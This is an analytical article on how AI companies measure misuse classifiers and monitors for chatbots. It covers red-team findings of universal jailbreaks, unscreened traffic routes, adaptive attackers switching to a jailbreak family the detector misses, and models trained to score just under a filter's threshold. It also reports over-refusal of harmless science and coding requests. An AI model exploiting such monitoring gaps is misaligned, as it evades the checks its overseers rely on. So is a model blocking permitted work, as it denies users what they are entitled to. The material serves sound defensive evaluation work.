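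Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

One vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison. At the first system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. But the low count is more impressive because they had more help with the two cascades. The company gave them sample questions and scoring guides, and paid more for universal jailbreaks.

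A bounty programme also doesn't reach every kind of attacker. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two external classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results are strong evidence that layering can reduce computation without an obvious loss of robustness, but weaker evidence that the final system is much harder to break than the earlier cascade.

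### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged content falls into a restricted category, such as help with weapons or detailed assistance with risky dual-use work. The system covers all of the agent's traffic, checking users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

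A topic filter sends many harmless biology questions to the slower model, so it uses more compute than a first stage that looks for signs of an attack. But to get past a topic filter, an attacker has to hide that the subject is biology, and sounding like an honest student doesn't help with that.

In July 2025, OpenAI reported a recall, or true positive rate, of 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor. Multiplying these figures gives 80%, but this is not the share of harmful exchanges that the system catches, because 96.0% is not the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage flags, and 83.8% is not the share of those that the second stage then flags.

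The 96.0% is the share of all biology content, including harmless questions, that the classifier recognized in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. Openly dangerous requests may be easier to recognize as biology, and disguised ones harder. OpenAI measured the 83.8% on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biologists, including borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor probably does better on plainly harmful requests, but it could do worse against new attacks. The system also checks both the request and the answer, which gives it several chances to catch an exchange. So 80% could be too low or too high, and the two published figures aren't enough to tell which.

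For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported recall for the whole two-stage system in both cybersecurity and biology, so there is no need to multiply the recall of the separate stages. It also added classifiers that read the activations of its Sol and Terra models. The first stage now consists of several topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. This "either may flag" rule raises the maximum recall the system can reach, but it also increases the amount of content the reasoning monitor must read.

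| Whole-system recall, GPT-5.6 | Request | Answer | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated with the "either may flag" formula. The correlation between misses is about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity if all the figures come from the same examples and the overall figures count an exchange as caught when the system flags either the request or the answer. Under the same assumptions, checking cybersecurity requests as well as answers adds less than one percentage point to recall. These examples were deliberately hard too, so the recall figures don't describe everyday traffic.

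The chatbot's own training to refuse is another layer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help with accidental misses, but a determined attacker tests the layers together. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts during testing, which ordinary attackers can't do. The tests therefore show that someone with inside knowledge can defeat all the layers at once, but they don't measure how easily an outsider could.

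OpenAI kept this misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra and strengthened the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because, according to OpenAI, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more kinds of request and gives the monitors more context so that they can catch misuse spread over several conversations.

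Astra also has a new monitor for actions that the model takes without the user's authorization. It reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model works, and can pause or end the conversation. It doesn't delay each action until the check is finished, so some harmful actions may happen before it intervenes.

### Human review as the last layer

People can check what the classifiers flag only if there are few enough cases. At five minutes each, the running example's 5,000 or so daily flags would take about 420 hours to review. With reviewers working 40 hours a week and flags arriving every day, the company would need about 74 full-time staff. Together they would spend seven and a half hours a day on the 90 harmful exchanges and the rest on false alarms. Reviewing everything the first stage flags would take about 46,000 hours a day.

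If reviewers confirmed 95% of the harmful exchanges and cleared 98% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged each day. Precision would rise from 1.8% to about 46%, which is still too low for banning people on one confirmed flag. Reviewers would also mistakenly clear about four harmful exchanges a day that the classifiers had caught. The reviewers' errors might also be correlated with the classifiers', since a reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict may defer to it, and a dual-use question can be as ambiguous to a person as to a model.

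Human review is usually too slow for deciding whether to show an answer, so it is better suited to decisions about accounts. The company can reduce the workload by reviewing only accounts with several flags. OpenAI tested its review process on two days of traffic from red-teamers. Every red-teamer active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned them. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the system persistently. It is much weaker evidence that the process would catch someone who sends two careful requests, since red-teamers have every reason to keep trying.

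### Traffic that the classifiers never see

A classifier can catch only what the company sends through it. If *S* is the share of harmful exchanges that the system screens, then

actual true positive rate = *S* × true positive rate on screened exchanges.

If one in ten harmful exchanges takes an unscreened route, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it screens catches only 81% of the total. The share of all traffic that the company screens can be a poor guide to *S*. An unscreened route might carry 1% of traffic, but if attackers learn about it and half of the harmful exchanges move there, the classifier catches only 45% of the total.

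Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Together they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that could have stopped even the less capable attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

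Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from planned red-teaming. That leaves only 62, which is reassuring, but like any classifier, the model can make mistakes. Because it checked only people's messages, it could also have missed conversations in which the request looked harmless and only the answer was dangerous.

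A single software setting, meant for internal use, caused the contractor gap by turning off both the blocking and the logging needed to review the exchanges later. Multiplying the miss rates of blocking and later review would have given a very low chance of both failing, but that calculation assumes they fail independently.

Some gaps in monitoring are known limits of a product. OpenAI doesn't run Astra's monitor for unauthorized actions on one of its older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitor covers requests that carry no record of the conversation, but it can't link those requests together or pause them automatically.

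A company can find gaps in screening by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers scored, separately for each product and type of account. This check is more direct than red-teaming, which won't reveal a gap if the testers use only screened routes, or the flag rate, which won't reveal one if the company calculates it from screened exchanges.

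## Estimating error rates when harmful examples are scarce

The running example assumes that the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, but a real company has to estimate both from data. Measuring a rate as low as 0.05% requires a very large sample, and the true positive rate is even harder to measure because an ordinary sample contains almost no harmful exchanges.

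### Measuring a rate of 0.05%

If a classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless exchanges, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.05%, since a classifier with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging none. In general, if an event never happens in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers apply this "rule of three" to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

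To estimate a small rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, a company needs about

*n* = (1.96 / *r*)² / *p*

harmless exchanges. Estimating 0.05% to within a fifth, or between 0.04% and 0.06%, takes about 190,000. The classifier would flag about 95 of them. Precision depends on that count of false alarms, so a classifier with a tenth of the false positive rate needs a sample ten times as large.

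Labelling errors can greatly inflate the measured false-alarm rate when the true rate is this low. Suppose that 0.1% of the 190,000 exchanges labelled harmless are in fact harmful and that the classifier catches 90% of those. The company then counts 171 correct flags as false alarms and measures a false-alarm rate of 0.14% instead of 0.05%. Unlabelled live traffic would give a better estimate, because only 1 in 100,000 of those exchanges is harmful. Treating them all as harmless raises the estimate only to 0.051%. The company can also correct a labelled set by having people reread the 266 or so flagged exchanges without telling them the classifier's verdict.

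The way a company collects harmless examples can also distort the measured false positive rate. *ConformalGuard* points out that "confirmed legitimate" emails are not a random sample, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations. In the extreme case, if a company counts exchanges as harmless only because its own classifier let them through, the measured false positive rate at the threshold it used is zero, however bad the classifier is.

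### Finding the harmful exchanges that got through

A random million exchanges in the running example contain about ten harmful ones. One person spending five minutes on each exchange would take about 40 years to read them all. If the classifier flagged nine of the ten harmful exchanges, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 384 harmful exchanges, or about 38 million random ones.

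Reading only the flagged exchanges is much less work, but it reveals no misses, so the classifier appears to catch everything. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results have the disease. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

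Begg and Greenes (1983) published a correction for cases in which doctors check at least some of the patients with normal results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction scales the biopsy results up to the full size of each group, giving about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

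Applied to an output classifier, the formula is

true positive rate = *n*₁*h*₁ / (*n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the harmful shares that reviewers find in a random sample of each.

The correction is unreliable when reviewers find very few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The effect is much larger in the running example if reviewers read all 5,090 flagged exchanges from one day and a random 100,000 of the unflagged ones.

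| Harmful exchanges found among the 100,000 | Estimated misses that day | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 47% |
| 2 | 200 | 31% |

The real figures are 10 misses and a true positive rate of 90%, and none of these results comes close to them. Reviewers have about a 90% chance of finding no misses. If they find none, there could still be up to 300 misses that day by the rule of three, and the true positive rate could be as low as 23%.

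Using different reviewers for flagged and unflagged exchanges causes another error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that both sensitivity and specificity look too high when doctors use a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones. A company would make this mistake if biologists reviewed the flagged exchanges and a language model checked the rest, because the model could miss the same disguised requests that the classifier missed.

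### Sampling by score

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on unflagged exchanges with high scores. To keep the estimate fair, the company gives each exchange a known chance of selection, π, and counts each harmful one that reviewers find as 1/π exchanges:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π*ᵢ* over the harmful exchanges found.

Suppose that eight of the day's ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. Reviewers read half of these and another 5,000 from the remaining 10 million or so. On average, they find four misses in the first group. Each counts as two because reviewers read half the group, so the estimate is eight misses and a true positive rate of about 92%. If they had read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random, they would have had a 1% chance of finding any misses.

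*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) shows that the estimates remain valid even when the classifier's scores aren't accurate probabilities, although accurate scores make them more precise. This matters because neural networks trained on rare categories often give poorly calibrated scores, as *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes. The method also works for false positives. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses it where there are too many negative examples to score them all. A company testing a slow new classifier could similarly run it mostly on exchanges that a fast probe flags as suspicious.

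Score-based sampling is poor at finding attacks that the classifier doesn't recognize at all. In the example, the other two misses score as low as ordinary traffic, and the reviewers have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding either. If they found one, it would count as about 2,000 misses. Choosing exchanges with a second classifier that makes different errors would help, as would following up reports from outside the company.

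### Test examples that are too easy

The precision calculations in earlier sections kept the true and false positive rates fixed while the base rate changed. In practice, a population with less disease often has milder cases too, and those are harder to detect. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, a problem that became known as spectrum bias.

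*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a companion who probably isn't, so the test looks more accurate than it would among women in the first days of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare hospital patients who have infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, 78% of positive results would be correct under the first pair of figures, but only 50% under the second.

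A test set made up mostly of openly harmful requests can overstate how many harmful requests a classifier catches in live traffic, where more of them may be disguised. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of blatant requests and 60% of disguised ones. On a test set with nine blatant requests for each disguised one, it catches about 95%. If half of the harmful requests in live traffic are disguised, it catches about 80% there.

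### Red-team attacks and opponents who adapt

Red-teamers can produce thousands of harmful examples, but their attacks may differ from those in live traffic. Paid experts who keep trying for weeks may be harder to stop than most real attackers. They may also miss a method circulating on a forum they don't read. Their attacks are therefore more useful for comparing two classifiers than for estimating how much real misuse either one catches.

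Thousands of attacks may also contain little independent evidence. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. In one published set of attacks, the prompts all contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. If *n* attacks come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they are worth about

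*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent attacks. With 20 methods, 50 attacks per method and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 attacks are worth about 39. The margin of error on a detection rate of 90% is then about 9 percentage points instead of 2.

The labels may also be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks by hand and found that the labels did not reliably indicate whether an answer could help someone do harm. They therefore describe their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

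Even a representative test becomes outdated when attackers learn from it or from their own failures. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 12 families of jailbreaks and found that detectors with a high AUC could still miss most attacks from a particular family. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks from 11 families and 20% from the twelfth. Its average across families is 89%. If attackers discover which family works and switch to it, the classifier catches only 20%. Past detection rates are therefore likely to overstate current ones. The company may not notice, because its records of blocked attacks mostly show the methods that fail.

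Retraining on the twelfth family may not solve the problem either. Some detectors compare each prompt with a set of reference examples, and the researchers found that changing those examples to catch more of one family could reduce detection of others. A company should therefore retest every family after each change and report the lowest detection rate along with the average.

Routine monitoring is unlikely to reveal such a change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that existing tools watch the mix of inputs, the classifier's scores or an estimate of its accuracy. The paper instead aims to keep the share of the classifier's verdicts that agree with the operator's own policy above a minimum. But agreement over all traffic barely changes when the classifier misses rare harms. If the classifier in the running example missed every harmful exchange, its daily errors would rise from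 5,010 to 5,100, and agreement would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Using a threshold on new data

The false positive rate can also change when harmless traffic changes. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used seven models that read both images and text as safety classifiers. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the safe training examples in the UnsafeBench benchmark and kept those thresholds fixed. The average false positive rate was between 5.4% and 6.0% on new examples from UnsafeBench, depending on how they calculated the scores, and between 16.2% and 17.4% on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

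Weng and colleagues also calibrated the scores to work better as probabilities, but the false positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench were still 17.4% and 19.5%. HoliSafe-Bench labels an image and a request together, whereas the first benchmark covers images alone, so the change between benchmarks is larger than a company would normally see from one month to the next.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested a more realistic change, from tidy written instructions to real users' prompts. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection. At its threshold, one detector flagged about 12% to 27% of harmless real prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Setting a threshold on only 200 prompts can push the true rate above 5% by chance, but rarely above about 9%.

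Completely unfamiliar harmless text can cause even larger errors. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe examples and flags whatever looks unusual. It is designed this way to avoid depending on known attacks, which soon go out of date. When the test included two kinds of harmless text absent from training, the false positive rate ranged from 12% to 92% across six models. Recalibrating with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data reduced the rate to at most 4.1%.

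The same problem can overwhelm a second-stage check. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a policy in which a classifier decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. Without the paper's calibration method, a threshold chosen so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases let it decide only 34% to 42% on three new benchmarks. A review team sized to handle the other 20% would have had roughly three times as much work, because 58% to 66% of cases were passed on.

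### What a statistical guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for setting a threshold on fresh safe examples, although they did not use this procedure in their experiments. If a company picks the threshold that flags a share *q* of *m* such examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most

*q* + √[ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)].

For 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.43 percentage points. With a target of 0.05%, the guarantee is then only that the rate is at most 0.48%, which allows up to 48,000 false alarms a day in the running example instead of 5,000. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 points would take about 7.4 million examples.

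The margin is so wide because the formula covers every possible threshold at once, including those that flag half of all exchanges, where chance variation is greatest. An exact binomial calculation concerns only the threshold in use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out the method, which Tong and colleagues published in 2018. Sort the scores of *n* harmless examples from lowest to highest and set the threshold so that only scores above the *k*th one count as flags. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a cap of α is then at most

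*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)*ʲ* α*ⁿ*⁻*ʲ*, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The company uses the smallest *k* for which this is at most 5%.

The next table gives the 95% upper limits from both methods for 100,000 harmless examples.

| Examples flagged | Exact binomial limit | Limit from Chen and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
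| 0 | 0.003% | 0.43% |
| 38 | 0.050% | 0.47% |
| 50 | 0.063% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 0.118% | 0.53% |

To guarantee a rate of at most 0.05%, the company can therefore allow 38 flags among the 100,000 examples. If it allowed 50, exactly 0.05% of the examples, the true rate would exceed the limit about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns against setting the threshold this way. For the classifier with normally distributed scores 4 standard deviations apart, the stricter threshold only slightly reduces the number of harmful exchanges caught, from 76 to about 74 a day.

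*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also describes a minimum sample size. Capping the false positive rate at 0.05% with 95% confidence takes at least 5,990 harmless examples, and with exactly that many, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. Conformal prediction needs only 1,999 for the same cap because it limits only the average false positive rate over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 1,999 examples, there is still about a 37% chance that the company's sample gives a true rate above 0.05%.

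These guarantees weaken when harmless traffic changes. *ConformalGuard* shows that if the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the old and new harmless traffic, the limit on the false positive rate rises from α to α + ε. A difference of one percentage point could therefore raise a guaranteed limit of 0.05% to 1.05%. A limit on false positives also does not limit misses. In the paper's test of Claude Sonnet 4 as a phishing detector, an ordinary threshold set for 1% false positives produced 4.0%. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

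### Training a chatbot against its own filter

A company can also invalidate its measured error rates by changing the chatbot, for example by training it to give answers that the output classifier lets through. An answer that would have been blocked has to score only slightly below the threshold to pass, so training can push answers toward the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. The flag rate falls whether the answers become safer or just score lower.

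Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a training method called Boundary Guidance that pushes answers away from the threshold in both directions. Let *t* be the probability that an answer is unsafe, *u* its value to the user, and λ the loss from blocking a safe answer, with the harm from showing an unsafe one set at 1. The expected value is

*u* − *t* if the system shows the answer,

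−(1 − *t*)λ if the system blocks it.

For a fixed *u*, the first expression falls as *t* rises toward the threshold, and the second rises as *t* moves above it. Answers near the threshold are therefore the worst, because that is where the system is most likely to show a harmful answer or block a safe one. Boundary Guidance rewards helpful answers that the classifier rates as clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

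Ball and Haupt trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter, and had GPT-4.1 grade the results. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell for every model, from 0.27 to 0.17 for the smallest and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the largest. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose significantly for two models and did not change significantly for the other two.

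Two variations on the reward caused problems. Without a separate reward for helpfulness, the smallest model refused almost everything, though the larger ones did well. In the other variation, the researchers rewarded the models for making their answers to unsafe requests more blatantly unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and the filter blocked 305 of the largest model's answers to 1,000 test questions, up from 33.

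The main experiment compares trained models with the originals, not with models trained simply to avoid the filter. It is good evidence that Boundary Guidance can improve a filtered chatbot, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the threshold. The argument also depends on the classifier's score being the true probability of harm. If the chatbot finds a harmful style of answer that scores near zero, Boundary Guidance rewards it as clearly safe. A company that trains its chatbot this way would have to measure both error rates again on the new model's answers, using people or an independent classifier to judge which are harmful.

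## What vendors' published false positive figures measure

AI companies publish figures for how rarely their classifiers get in the way of harmless users, but the figures count different things. Five are in use:

- the flag rate, or share of all traffic that the classifier flags
- the rise in refusals over the same model without a classifier
- the error rate on a set of harmless test prompts
- the share of sessions in which a flag sent the user to a weaker model
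- the percentage reduction from an earlier version, sometimes without the earlier figure

Readers can easily mistake any of the vendors' published figures for a false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points and had a 26% error rate on graduate-level chemistry questions.

### When a flag rate can stand in for a false positive rate

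At a base rate of *P*,

flag rate = *P* × TPR + (1 − *P*) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the running example this is 0.0009% + 0.05% = 0.0509%, so the flag rate is less than 2% higher than the false positive rate. When harm is rare, the false positive rate is roughly the flag rate multiplied by (1 − precision). The two are therefore close as long as most flags are false.

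The flag rate and the false positive rate differ more when harmful exchanges are more common. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same classifier flags 0.14% of traffic, nearly three times its false positive rate. A rule against spam could have a base rate that high, as could a rule against nerve agents on a day when an automated attack tool sends 10,000 requests. The two rates also differ substantially when the false positive rate is very low. If it were 0.001%, the classifier in the running example would raise 100 false alarms a day and catch 90 harmful exchanges, so its flag rate would be almost double its false positive rate.

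In all these cases, the flag rate overestimates the false positive rate. A company with a flag rate of 0.05% can therefore be confident that it flags at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But a classifier that missed every attack could have the same flag rate.

### Anthropic's figures from 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic has published the longest series of such figures. Most of its systems restrict information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

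| System | Published figure | What it counts | Subject restricted | Model guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Improved version | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Chemical-weapons version | +0.38 points | Rise in refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) |
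| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | Queries refused | CBRN | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | Queries refused | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | Queries refused | CBRN | Claude Opus 4 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 0.050% | Queries flagged in a trial | CBRN | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The 44% and 1.74% figures can be compared fairly because both systems had the same constitution, guarded the same model and handled the same kind of traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved version also let fewer of the recorded attacks through, so the company didn't achieve the drop just by raising the threshold. However, red-teamers had aimed those attacks at the prototype.

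The next step down, to 0.38 points, is harder to interpret because the rules now covered only chemical weapons. The quantity also changed, to

rise in refusals = share flagged − share flagged that the model would have refused anyway.

The classifiers may therefore have flagged more than 0.38% of conversations. The rise better measures what users lose, while the flag rate is more useful for estimating reviewers' workload.

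A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues noted when they announced the work that the rise was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have blocked some users. The error bars treat the refusal rates with and without classifiers as two separate proportions, so the model's own refusals add noise to both. Counting the conversations that the classifiers stopped would have given a clearer answer. If there were 19, the 95% confidence interval for the share stopped would run from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

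Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with this 0.38%. They call the 0.38% a refusal rate, but it was a rise in refusals. The units may also differ, since the older figure comes from a sample of conversations and the newer one is per query. If conversations averaged eight queries and flags were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, and the improvement would disappear. However, the newer classifiers also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would normally mean more false alarms.

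A better baseline is the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers and refused 0.073% of queries. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. About 93% of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% happened before the new designs were introduced.

The closest match in the table is between the single exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade of two external classifiers (0.036%). Both guarded Claude Opus 4, and both figures come from the first week after launch. The rates suggest that the cascade reduced computation without blocking more people.

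The final system's rate of 0.050% is about 39% higher than the cascade's, or 1,400 more flags a day in the running example. One reason may be that its probe tends to flag harmless science questions. But the 0.050% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a company runs classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything. In live use, a blocked user may rephrase the question and set off a second flag, or give up and send nothing more. More people may also test the limits in the first week after a launch.

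The series also shows that a test set predicts live traffic only roughly. The researchers set the thresholds of the rebuilt older system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The test set overstated the rate in this case, but a test set can also understate it, since a threshold set on one public collection can flag two or three times as large a share of another.

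### Sessions and percentage reductions

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers several kinds of safeguard, and it can't be converted into a rate per exchange without knowing how many exchanges are flagged in each session. Suppose every session has 20 exchanges and 5% of sessions contain a flag. The classifiers flag 0.25% of all exchanges if each of those sessions has one flag, and 5% if they flag every exchange in those sessions.

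Even a count of flags can understate the effect on users, since one fallback early in a session can affect every later answer.

The launch figure also went out of date quickly. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

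In August, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks. That could mean a fall from 10% of exchanges to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. In the running example, the first would mean 850,000 fewer fallbacks a day, and the second 8,500 fewer.

Total fallbacks fell by less than the 85% drop in biology fallbacks, unless other kinds fell as steeply. If biology caused a tenth of a product's fallbacks and nothing else changed, the total fell by 8.5%. If it caused half, the total fell by about 43%. A medical student would therefore have noticed a much larger improvement than a programmer.

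On the launch page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies the 85% figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional research questions stayed blocked, so the two versions of the claim agree only if such questions made up almost none of the original fallbacks. If they made up 10%, an 85% cut in all biology fallbacks would require a cut of about 94% in the elementary ones, and an 85% cut in the elementary ones would reduce the total by only about 77%.

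The same page describes the cybersecurity improvement in two ways. According to the summary, the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down, the 60% is the average reduction in interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. These claims are different because an intervention can be a correct block. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) made the more careful claim that "some users" could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session.

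The baseline for the 60% reduction is also unclear. The launch page compares the new safeguards with the "previous" ones on Fable 5, which could mean the original classifier or the stricter one from July. For example, if the July classifier raised interventions from 100 to 150 over the same number of sessions and the September one lowered them to 60, the reduction would be 60% from July but 40% from launch.

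### Harmless requests and unintended blocks

Anthropic also defines a false positive in more than one way. The Fable 5.1 launch page defines it as a flag on benign content, while the model's technical report, *System Card* (2026), defines it as a flag on a use that "the classifier is not intended to block".

The two definitions differ on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Blocking a harmless request in the margin is a false positive under the first definition but arguably correct under the second. The August announcement uses both definitions. It first defines false positives as flags on out-of-scope content, but later counts low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives too.

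The choice can change a headline figure even when everyone agrees on the counts. Part of the cybersecurity improvement came from letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 100 requests in some period and the new ones stop 40 of them.

| Type of request | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability searches by defenders | 40 | 0 |
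| Ordinary coding, flagged by mistake | 40 | 20 |
| Requests to write exploits | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%. Flags on harmless requests fall from 80 to 20 (75%). Unintended flags, judged by the rules in force at the time, fall from 40 to 20 (50%). All three percentages are correct, but only the last measures whether the classifier got better at following its rules.

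The number of interventions may matter most to a user who just wants the work done. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. But researchers who want to know whether classifiers are becoming more accurate need a figure that excludes the effect of rule changes.

### Results from independent testers

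Outside testers have used their own benchmarks to measure how often Fable 5's original safeguards intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

| Test | Share of tasks or questions refused or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 9% |
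| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI, a testing company | Nearly 100% |

None of these results contradicts Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary traffic, and a long task gives the classifiers many chances to flag something.

An average score across benchmarks can hide a high refusal rate on one of them. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with a weaker model answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop implies that the safeguards refused at least 37.6% of those questions.

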